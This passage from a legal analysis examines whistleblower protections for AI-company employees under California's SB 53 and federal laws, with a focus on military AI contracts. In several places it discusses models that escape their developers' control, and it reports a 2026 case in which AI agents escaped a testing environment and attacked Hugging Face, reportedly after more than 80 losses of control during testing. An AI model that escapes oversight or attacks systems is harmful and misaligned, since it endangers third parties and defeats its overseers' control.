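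The first of these rights is useful because SB 53 created many duties that a company can breach. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also follow its own published safety framework. An engineer in any department may report that her company has ignored one of these duties without having to estimate how many people might die.

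These duties could apply to a military model too. Under the act, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and the Pentagon is a third party. If a company supplied the Pentagon with a version it had retrained to refuse fewer requests, and the retraining counted as a substantial modification, the company would have to publish a transparency report, although it could redact details to protect national security. An employee who knew that the company had not published the report could report a breach of the law.

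### The exception for the federal government

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin argues that lawful activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful and harmed people's health for decades.

No public document explains why the legislature added the exception. One plausible reason is that a state has little constitutional power to supervise the federal government. But protecting an employee from her private employer is different from supervising the Pentagon, so the legislature could probably have written a narrower exception.

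SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract forbade the company to reveal a classified use to anyone without clearance, the company could not obey that term and also let an engineer describe the use to California's Attorney General, so SB 53 would probably not apply. It would be more likely to apply if she had told only her manager, who had clearance, because few contracts would require the company to dismiss her for that. Employees who have not seen the contract cannot check whether it conflicts with SB 53. Section 1102.5, a separate law, does not contain this exception.

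#### A lawful strike that kills more than 50 people

Suppose a covered employee warns her director that a model is unreliable. Military officers later use the model to help choose a target, and the strike kills enough people to meet SB 53's threshold. If the strike is lawful, the exception removes her protection under SB 53.

She would probably have failed even without the exception. The model did not help create any of the listed weapons, and it did not evade anyone's control. Officers chose the target, so there was human oversight, and a lawful killing in war is not murder. Deleting the exception would therefore do little for employees who object to using AI in ordinary military targeting.

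#### The same strike, if it was unlawful

The exception no longer applies, but the danger the employee reports still has to fall within one of the three categories. If an officer examined the evidence and deliberately ordered an unlawful attack, a human was in control, so the second category does not apply. SB 53 would protect her warning if the model was likely to select and attack people by itself, and a human who did the same would be guilty of murder.

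Many real cases would fall between these two. An officer might approve hundreds of the model's suggestions a day without time to examine any of them. The employee could argue that this is not "meaningful" oversight, much as Turner did in his Framework. The company could reply that the model only made recommendations and that the officer carried out the attack. The act does not resolve this dispute or specify whether "lawful" refers to American law, international law or both.

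Section 1102.5 would be the safer basis for her report because it covers a suspected war crime regardless of the number of deaths or who gave the order.

#### A model that escapes control during a military test

This danger does fit the definition, because a model that evades its user's control is in the third category, but the test itself is lawful federal activity. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that employees have no protection if a federal agency accidentally kills people with an out-of-control AI system.

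A narrower reading of the exception is at least as good. Although the government chose to run the test, the risk comes partly from how the developer built and trained a model that could escape. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A covered employee would do well to focus her report on the company's training and safeguards rather than the Pentagon's decision to test.

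Critics of the exception overlook that it applies only to the definition of catastrophic risk. A loss of control that causes death or injury is a critical safety incident whether or not the risk was catastrophic. If a model escaped its developer's control and injured a single soldier, the developer would have to report the incident to the state, unless its contract strictly conflicted with that duty. If the developer failed to report it, any employee could report that failure.

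#### A false statement about risk

Suppose a company announces that it monitors all its models for signs that they are evading control, but it supplies one for a classified network that it cannot monitor. The statement would be materially misleading about how the company manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 forbids such statements unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Any employee could report the statement to her manager or a government agency. The federal exception would not prevent this, because the breach would be the company's own statement, not anything the Pentagon did.

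Whether SB 53 covers a false statement depends partly on its subject. If the company falsely denied that officers used its model to choose targets, the denial would probably not concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, though it might break consumer protection law. The company may also leave out facts to protect national security if it describes the kind of redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy permits.

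### How the bill became narrower

Wiener's first attempt to regulate advanced AI was SB 1047, whose whistleblower protections covered contractors and advisers as well as employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. He then appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 extending whistleblower protection to contractors and third parties.

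SB 53 was still mainly a whistleblower bill when the Senate passed it on 28 May 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Wiener added the transparency duties in July. Most of the amendments that narrowed the bill in ways that affected employees came between 2 and 5 September, a few weeks before Newsom signed it. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the main changes.

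| | Earlier versions | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Protected | Not protected |
| Lawful federal activity | No exception | Excluded from catastrophic risk |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Highest penalty for breaking the transparency rules | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Updating which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

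It is unclear who asked for which change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not remember the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The newspaper noted that the federal exception came less than two months after the Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies, but the timing alone does not show that the agreements led to it.

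### The criticisms and the case for the law

Critics object most to the threshold. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person. An engineer can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of system might harm, so she may stay silent because she cannot tell whether the law protects her. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths, a few at a time in different places, might never legally present a catastrophic risk. Mistakes in military targeting could easily follow that pattern.

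The law also does not expressly protect disclosures to the public, even when the danger is imminent. The maximum penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000, compared with $1 million for breaking the transparency rules. The San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53 protects fewer people and covers fewer kinds of danger than federal laws for aviation, cars and railways.

Wiener called SB 53 "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The idea already existed in aviation and railways, but it was new for AI companies in California.

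Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He argued that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that companies had legitimate fears about their trade secrets. The argument about trade secrets is weak, because the law protects only reports to managers and public authorities, and the authorities' copies are exempt from public records requests. Extending the law to contractors would not have allowed anyone to give secrets to the press. His argument about unfair use is stronger. With wider coverage, more people who lost their jobs for ordinary reasons could claim that they had raised a safety concern, and the employer would then have to meet a demanding standard of proof.

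Ziosi and colleagues defend the act's general approach. They argue that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, so SB 53 lets developers design their own safeguards and gives officials ways to check their claims. That is a reasonable way to regulate a fast-changing technology, but it depends on officials finding out when a claim is false. Employees and contractors are the people most likely to know, and the legislature did not extend the act's protection for reporting risks to contractors.

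### What has happened since January 2026

No employee is publicly known to have sued under section 1107.1. The first serious test of SB 53 concerned the duty to report incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. According to Mission Local, a state emergency official said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

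A model that had evaded its developer's control carried out the cyberattack autonomously, so the attack matched two of the three categories of catastrophic risk, but it did not cause enough harm to qualify. An OpenAI employee who had warned of it in June would have had to argue that the next escape could hurt more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. She would have been safer reporting a breach of SB 53, if she had evidence that OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were false.

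In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On 16 November, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He also accused it of obstructing his investigations, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

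#### Attempts to amend the law

The legislature did not lower the threshold in its 2026 session. It passed two separate laws on independent audits of AI, AB 1405 and SB 813, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes.

On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, that would lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Wiener supports amending his law, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. Encode AI is co-sponsoring the bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill cannot advance until the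 legislature returns in January.

Lowering the threshold to one death would remove the most common objection to SB 53. It would help people who object to military contracts much less, because the definition of catastrophic risk would still exclude lawful strikes unless the legislature also changed the federal exception and the three categories.

#### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override, or pre-empt, SB 53. In November 2025 Congress was considering such a measure as part of the annual defence bill, and California Attorney General Bonta joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general against it (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains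 in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

The next attempt to block state AI laws may come in the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft not yet formally introduced, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California could argue that SB 53's whistleblower sections regulate employment and should survive. But if the act blocked SB 53's transparency duties, employees could no longer report breaches of them, and most staff would lose the rights SB 53 had added. Section 1102.5 applies to every industry, so a law aimed at AI development should not affect it.

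#### The first official figures

The Attorney General must publish anonymised, combined information about covered employees' reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports the office has received. The published figures will be incomplete because they need not include reports that stayed inside a company or came from employees who were not covered. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise national security, which could exclude reports about military models.

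## Federal routes for people who work on military contracts

Some federal whistleblower laws apply to companies that sell to the Pentagon, so they fill part of the gap left by SB 53's federal exception. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the United States Code, which protects employees of defence contractors, is the most useful to a worried AI researcher. The False Claims Act applies when a company deceives the government, and the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts apply when it deceives investors.

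| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4701 | Employees of Pentagon and NASA contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a breach of law on a contract; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, or company staff who handle misconduct | Complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general, then federal court; reinstatement, back pay and damages |
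| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | Knowing deception to obtain federal money | A supervisor, the government, or a court through a sealed lawsuit | Federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud on shareholders and some other kinds of fraud | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | Complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days, then federal court; reinstatement and back pay |
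| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC, in writing | Federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |

### Section 4701: dangers on a defence contract

Section 4701 might protect the scientist who warned her vice president that a model was too unreliable for military use. Its current text, reproduced in *Contractor Employees*, covers a danger to public health or safety as well as violations of the law. It sets no minimum number of deaths and makes no exception for lawful government activity.

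The danger must be "substantial and specific". Whistleblower protection for federal employees has used the same wording for decades, so courts can draw on those cases. In one, Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told a newspaper in 2003 that accidents had increased on a parkway where she had too few officers on patrol. The appeals court that revived her claim in 2010 considered how likely and how serious the harm was, and how soon it might come. She got her job back the following year. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe.

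The scientist would therefore have a stronger case with test results than with a general prediction. If she can show that the model mistakes ambulances for military trucks in one image out of ten, and that a command is about to use it on such images, she has described a specific danger. It is less certain that "public" safety includes civilians in a country the United States is bombing, because the section does not define "public."

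She also has to choose the recipient carefully, because section 4701 is stricter than section 1102.5 and protects an internal report only if the recipient is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A team leader may not meet that test, though a vice president may, so sending a copy to the compliance department would be prudent. Section 4701 doesn't protect reports to journalists, unlike the law for federal employees, which allowed Chambers to speak to a newspaper.

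#### Commercial software and "other transactions"

Section 4701 has no exception for commercial products, so selling the same model to banks does not exempt a company. But the section protects employees of contractors and grantees, and the Pentagon often buys new technology through an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement that avoids most procurement rules. The statute that authorises these arrangements describes them as transactions other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025 as an other transaction for a prototype. If a company has no ordinary defence contract, its staff may have no claim under section 4701.

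Google's employees have a better argument. Google has held an ordinary cloud computing contract with the Pentagon since 2022, which makes it a defence contractor whatever form its Gemini agreement takes. The section requires mismanagement, waste and breaches of law to relate to a contract, but it does not expressly require this of public dangers. A Google scientist could therefore argue that, to be protected, she need only work for a contractor and report such a danger. A court might hold that Congress meant only dangers arising from the contracted work.

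Companies also tend to sign military contracts through subsidiaries. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, so a researcher at the parent company would have to show that her own employer is also a contractor or subcontractor. An employee would do well to have a lawyer check these arguments before she reports, because she cannot take the report back if she later learns that the section does not cover her.

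#### Intelligence agencies

Section 4701 does not apply to the intelligence agencies, several of which, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Pentagon. It also does not protect a contractor's employee if her report concerns an intelligence agency's activities or if she learned the information while working for such an agency. Much of the surveillance that employees objected to in 2026 therefore falls outside the section's protection. OpenAI says that the intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its models, so the exception may matter less to its staff for now.

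In 2018, Congress extended a separate protection in the National Security Act to employees of intelligence contractors. It covers much the same subjects, including danger to the public, but it leaves enforcement to the President and gives a dismissed employee no right to sue over the reprisal.

#### Getting a remedy

An employee has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The Pentagon therefore decides first whether a supplier punished someone for criticising a Pentagon programme. It can order the company to reinstate and compensate her. If it refuses to order this, or has not decided within 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The standard of proof is much the same as under section 1102.5.

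Both houses of Congress passed bills in 2026 to strengthen the section. The Senate approved its version, S. 4631, without objection on 21 May, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), and the House passed H.R. 5578 on 20 July. The House debate in the Congressional Record (2026) cites an inspector general's finding that weak protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward. Both bills would protect employees who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract, and former employees who made their report before they left. They would also stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed in advance to keep these claims out of court.

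The bills would also close a loophole that lets a company retaliate against an employee when a Pentagon official orders it to. Current law allows this if the order leaves the company no choice and the official has the authority to give it. Under the bills, no official would have that authority. Aaron Killgore encountered this problem when his company fired him hours after an Army official complained about him.

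The Senate bill deletes the exception for intelligence agencies, but the House bill keeps it. The National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) mistakenly says the House bill ends the exception too. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* correctly reports that the House bill leaves out intelligence contractors, and adds that Congress has to settle the differences before either bill can go to the President. Neither bill mentions other transactions, so the doubt about AI prototypes would remain under either one.

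### The False Claims Act: deceiving the government

The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly deceives the government to obtain its money. It defines a claim as a request for payment "under a contract or otherwise", so it also covers other transactions. A company that violates the Act owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The person suing files the case under seal so that the Justice Department can investigate and decide whether to take it over before the company learns of it.

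Suppose an AI company tells the Pentagon that its model identified vehicles correctly in 95% of tests, when its engineers had recorded 70%, and then sends an invoice. An engineer who knows the real figure could sue under the False Claims Act. If she only told her manager and was fired for trying to stop the deception, the act would still entitle her to reinstatement and double back pay.

A similar case about ordinary software succeeded. James Glenn, who worked for a Danish distributor of Cisco's products, found that outsiders could break into Cisco's video surveillance system. He reported the flaw in 2008 and soon lost his job. Cisco kept selling the system to American public bodies for several years, and in 2019 it paid $8.6 million to settle his lawsuit.

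The false statement also has to be material, which means capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a breach, that is very strong evidence that the breach is not material. The act is therefore a poor fit for most objections to the 2026 contracts, because the Pentagon asked for a model without binding limits on lawful use, and a supplier that delivers one has not deceived it.

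The act could work against a safety-minded supplier. If a company promised to remove a filter that blocks lawful requests, but secretly kept it and billed for removing it, the company would be defrauding the Pentagon. An engineer who reported the hidden filter might have a stronger claim than a colleague who reported that removing such a filter was dangerous.

### Securities law: the complaint about Google and an Israeli contractor

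A listed company may not mislead investors about important facts. In August 2025, a former Google employee used this rule to file a complaint with the SEC over an alleged breach of the company's voluntary AI principles. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) made the complaint public on 1 February 2026.

According to internal documents attached to the complaint, Google's cloud division received a support request in July 2024 from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The sender wanted Gemini to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and after several messages the customer reported that the problem had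 resolved itself. The complaint says that the footage came from operations in Gaza, but gives no specific evidence for this.

Google's 2018 limits on weapons and surveillance were still in force at the time. The former employee argued that Google had violated these limits while repeating them in federal filings, and so had misled investors and regulators. The employee told The Washington Post that Google's internal ethics reviews were normally "robust", but the opposite for Israel and Gaza.

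Google denied that it had broken its principles. It said it had answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. But that sum could buy more than Google suggested. The newspaper found that Google charged 15 cents a minute for tracking objects in video, after 1,000 free minutes. If the customer was using that service, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage. Still, a small bill and a short exchange with a help desk are weak evidence of a military partnership.

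The SEC declined to comment and is not known to have taken any public action against Google over the complaint. It does not have to investigate every complaint it receives.

#### What would have to be proved

To win such a case, the SEC would first have to prove that the company made a false or misleading statement of fact. Courts treat many corporate codes as aspirations rather than factual claims. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had deceived shareholders by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. Google's promise was more definite, because it named applications that the company would not pursue. But one support ticket might show that an employee broke the policy, rather than that Google never intended to follow it.

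The statement must also matter to a reasonable investor. An account worth $200 a month is too small to meaningfully affect Alphabet's profits. The former employee's lawyers could argue that the principles mattered to investors because Google adopted them to end a staff revolt, and secretly breaching them risked another. That argument would be stronger with evidence that managers knew about military use and concealed it. The SEC would also have to show at least negligence, and for the most serious charges, recklessness or an intention to deceive.

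An employee can be protected even if the SEC never brings a case, because her belief that the company broke the law only has to be reasonable. Dodd-Frank protects her only if she reported to the SEC before the retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects reports to a supervisor, but it mainly covers listed companies such as Alphabet. The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), these awards have totaled more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

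Unlisted companies may not deceive their investors either, so staff at a private AI laboratory can also use this route. In August, for example, an AI startup and its former chief executive settled with the SEC over alleged misrepresentations (Appel, 2026, *AI startup and former CEO settle with SEC over alleged material misrepresentations*).

Because Google withdrew its pledge in February 2025, a similar complaint about the 2026 contract would have little basis. OpenAI has made more specific public statements, including that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters. An employee with documents showing that this was false, and that investors had relied on such assurances, would have the beginnings of a securities complaint. She would not need to show that the military had used the model illegally.

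### Classified information

All these laws assume that the employee may lawfully give her information to the recipient. If the information is classified, the recipient must have a security clearance or other legal authority to see it, and a need to know it for official work. A manager without clearance doesn't qualify, nor does an ordinary employment lawyer. The employee must also use a secure channel. Sending a classified document to the right inspector general by ordinary email would still break the rules.

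A complaint about a military programme would naturally go to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has a procedure for classified complaints. A complaint about intelligence work can also go to the inspector general of the agency concerned or of the intelligence community as a whole. In Congress, the main recipients are the House and Senate intelligence committees and, for military programmes, the armed services committees. Members of Congress do not need a clearance, but their staff do, so a local congressional office is the wrong place to describe a secret system.

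The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees of intelligence contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees herself, but she must first give notice and follow the agency's security instructions. The act covers serious abuses and breaches of law but expressly excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an engineer who thinks that a lawful surveillance programme is wrong does not have an urgent concern.

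Most AI researchers have no clearance, and much of what they know is unclassified. This may include results from a company's own tests, the published terms of a contract and a manager's instruction in an ordinary meeting. A careful employee who reports a concern would keep to such facts where possible, and would ask an inspector general's office how to pass on anything that may be classified before writing it down.

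#### Disclosure to the press

Giving classified information to a journalist can be a crime under the Espionage Act, punishable by up to ten years in prison per count. Courts have not accepted the defence that the public needed to know. Reality Winner was working for a National Security Agency contractor when she sent The Intercept a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. She pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to five years and three months. None of the whistleblower laws in the table would have protected her.

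#### The state secrets privilege

An employee who reports correctly may still be unable to prove her case, because the government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The privilege applies if there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military or diplomatic secrets. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. Only the government can assert the privilege, but it can do so even in a lawsuit between private parties.

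The court then decides whether the case can go on without the secret evidence. It dismisses the claim if the employee cannot prove it without that evidence, if the company cannot properly defend itself without it, or if a trial would create too great a risk of disclosure. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit voted six to five to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary in San Jose, for the last of these reasons. Five men had accused the company of helping to arrange the flights that carried them to secret detention and torture. The court dismissed the case before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

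In 2004, a judge also dismissed a lawsuit by the whistleblower Sibel Edmonds because of the state secrets privilege. The FBI had ended its contract with Edmonds, a translator, in 2002 after she alleged security breaches in her unit. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that her allegations had contributed to the FBI's decision.

An AI engineer's claim would have a better chance if it did not depend on what the military did with the model. The date of her report, her manager's reply and her performance reviews are usually unclassified, and they may be enough to show why the company dismissed her. The case becomes difficult if the company disputes whether her fear was reasonable, because the evidence may be in records that neither side can show to a jury.

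### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its early supporters included three Republican and three Democratic senators. The Act would apply to AI employees in general, not only defence contractors, so it would remove the problem of other transactions.

The bill would protect an employee who reports a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal a model, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold explain that she could report to appropriate government officials or inside her company, but the bill would not protect reports to the media or campaign groups, or warnings of highly speculative harms. She could not sign these rights away. According to congress.wiki, she could complain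 to the Labor Department, then sue in federal court if the department did not act, and the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

The bill has made little progress. wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the amendment because it also covers contractors.

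On 23 July, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its own defence bill, according to BillTrack50. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, which combined the version it had approved in June with the one the House passed in July. An amendment still waiting for the Senate floor could enter that text only if the negotiators added it. If the present Congress does not enact these protections, in the defence bill or separately, before it ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. The two bills to strengthen section 4701 have the same deadline.

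The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, includes its own whistleblower protections. It would also block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California employees could lose some of their rights under SB 53 as a result.

Among employees who object to a lawful military contract, Grassley's bill would most help those who think the model does not work well enough. They could warn the government that their company was ignoring a dangerous error rate without having to identify a broken law, predict 50 deaths or work out whether their employer counts as a defence contractor. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not exclude lawful federal activity.

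It would help much less with an objection like Turner's to lawful surveillance, because building a profile of someone from purchased data may violate that person's privacy without endangering their health or safety. It also would not help a pacifist who accepts that the model is accurate but refuses to help the military kill anyone with it.

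## Protection for refusing work, protesting or quitting on grounds of conscience

A pacifist who refuses to help build a targeting system has not reported anything, so whistleblower laws do not protect her. Other laws might, but they differ in which actions they protect and whether the employee's reasons matter. For instance, an engineer who signs a protest letter may have more protection than one who turns down an assignment.

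### Refusing a task

Subsection (c) of section 1102.5, in FindLaw's copy, forbids employers from punishing someone who refuses to take part in work that "would result in a violation" of a statute or regulation. The words "would result" make refusing riskier than reporting. A reasonable belief is enough for a report, but in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal held that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would actually have broken the law.

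Suppose an engineer reasonably but wrongly believes that a tool for matching personal data breaks a surveillance law. The section protects her if she tells her manager so, but not if she only refuses to build the tool. She would be better off explaining her suspicion before she refuses, although the company could still argue that it dismissed her for the refusal and not for the report.

The subsection does not specify who has to commit the violation, so an engineer could argue that it protects her if she refuses work that would help the Pentagon break the law. She would have to prove that the work would do so. The subsection does not protect her if she refuses lawful work. For example, if her manager tells her to retrain a model to decline fewer military requests, and no law forbids this, the company can dismiss her for refusing.

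### Dismissal against public policy

California's courts have also created their own protection. Gordon Tameny worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco) for 15 years and managed its relations with independent petrol stations around Bakersfield. He said Arco had pressed him to "threaten [and] cajole" the dealers into keeping their prices at or below a level it had chosen, which would have been illegal price-fixing. When he refused, Arco fired him and recorded the reason as incompetence.

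In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980), Arco accepted before the Supreme Court of California that an employee dismissed for refusing to commit a crime could sue, but only for breach of contract. Justice Tobriner disagreed, because an employer's duty not to demand a crime comes from the law rather than the employment contract. Dismissing someone for refusing is therefore a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award punitive damages as well as compensation.

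Courts later kept this exception to at-will employment narrow. The dismissal must violate a fundamental policy that benefits the public and was already expressed in the constitution or a statute at the time. Typically, the employee was dismissed for refusing to break a law, performing a legal duty, exercising a legal right or reporting a violation.

Richard Green's case tested how closely the policy must be tied to a statute. He inspected parts for Ralee Engineering, which supplied Boeing and the warplane manufacturer Northrop. He said he noticed from 1990 that Ralee was shipping parts that had failed inspection, and he complained to his managers and the company's president. Ralee changed its practice for Northrop, whose contract required it, but kept sending such parts to Boeing. In March 1991 it closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed Green while keeping several other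 night inspectors, some of them less experienced.

In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), the employer, Ralee, argued that no statute specifically prohibited what it had done. The Supreme Court of California held that safety regulations can also express public policy if an agency adopted them to carry out a statute. Green, the dismissed employee, needed only a reasonable suspicion of a violation, not proof. The ruling let him take his claim to trial but did not decide why Ralee had dismissed him.

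Although Ralee also made military parts, Green's claim relied on federal rules for passenger aircraft. An engineer who finds a similar fault in a targeting model would struggle to find equivalent rules. She cannot rely on the company's published AI principles either, because the court in Green's case repeated an earlier holding that the tort is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies". The Court of Appeal held in *Grinzi v. San Diego Hospice* (2004) that the First Amendment cannot be the basis for such a claim.

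An employee who can point to a breach of law can use the tort to seek punitive damages in addition to what section 1102.5 offers. But the tort covers only dismissal, not a demotion or a bad review, and the employer does not bear the heavy burden of proof that section 1102.6 imposes.

### Political activity

Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code protect employees' political activity, and they apply even if no one has broken another law. Section 1101 bars employers from adopting any rule or policy that stops employees from taking part in politics or tends to control their political activities. Section 1102 bars employers from threatening to fire employees to make them follow or give up a course of political action. Both sections cover managers as well as junior staff, and employees can sue for damages.

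Courts have read "political activity" to include much more than parties and elections. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that it includes supporting a cause, such as gay rights, and trying to win other people over to it. In *Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication* (2003), the Court of Appeal allowed a newspaper editor to pursue his claim that his employer had fired him for criticising a member of Congress on the radio.

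This protection applies only if the employer acted because of the employee's politics. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a financial adviser at Morgan Stanley who had won a seat on a county board. The firm had made him choose between the two jobs because it thought they conflicted, not because of his opinions. An AI company could similarly argue that it dismissed an engineer for leaking a document or disrupting the office.

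No known California ruling settles whether criticizing an employer's own contracts counts as political activity. An engineer has a good argument that it does when the contract is already a matter of national politics. For instance, anyone who signed the employees' brief supporting Anthropic publicly took a side against the government.

The company's best reply is that choosing customers is a business decision, and that an employee who attacks that decision is criticising her employer, not taking part in politics. A letter that asks Congress to restrict surveillance is therefore safer than one that only asks Pichai to turn down a contract. Most of the 2026 letters fell between the two, because they addressed companies but argued about what governments should be able to do with AI. If a company let some employees praise the contract in public but punished others for criticising it, that would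 be useful evidence that it was controlling their politics.

### Joint protest under federal labour law

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Employees cannot sue under the Act themselves. Instead, they have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), whose general counsel, a presidential appointee, decides whether to prosecute the employer.

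The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others, or who effectively recommend such actions. Courts also exclude managers who set company policy. Kalinowski, who led a team at OpenAI, was therefore probably outside the act, as were many of the directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter to Pichai. Supervisor status depends on a person's duties rather than their job title. A "lead" engineer who only gives technical advice may well be an employee under the act, and someone with a more modest title who assigns the team's work may be a supervisor.

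#### Whether a customer is a working condition

Covered employees still have to connect their protest to their own interests as employees. The NLRB's lawyers considered this requirement in July 2026, in a case about Microsoft. In 2024, two employees organised a protest at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, against its sale of cloud services to the Israeli government. Security staff repeatedly asked them to move the protest to nearby public property. Microsoft fired the two employees after they went ahead on company land, with amplification and a large crowd.

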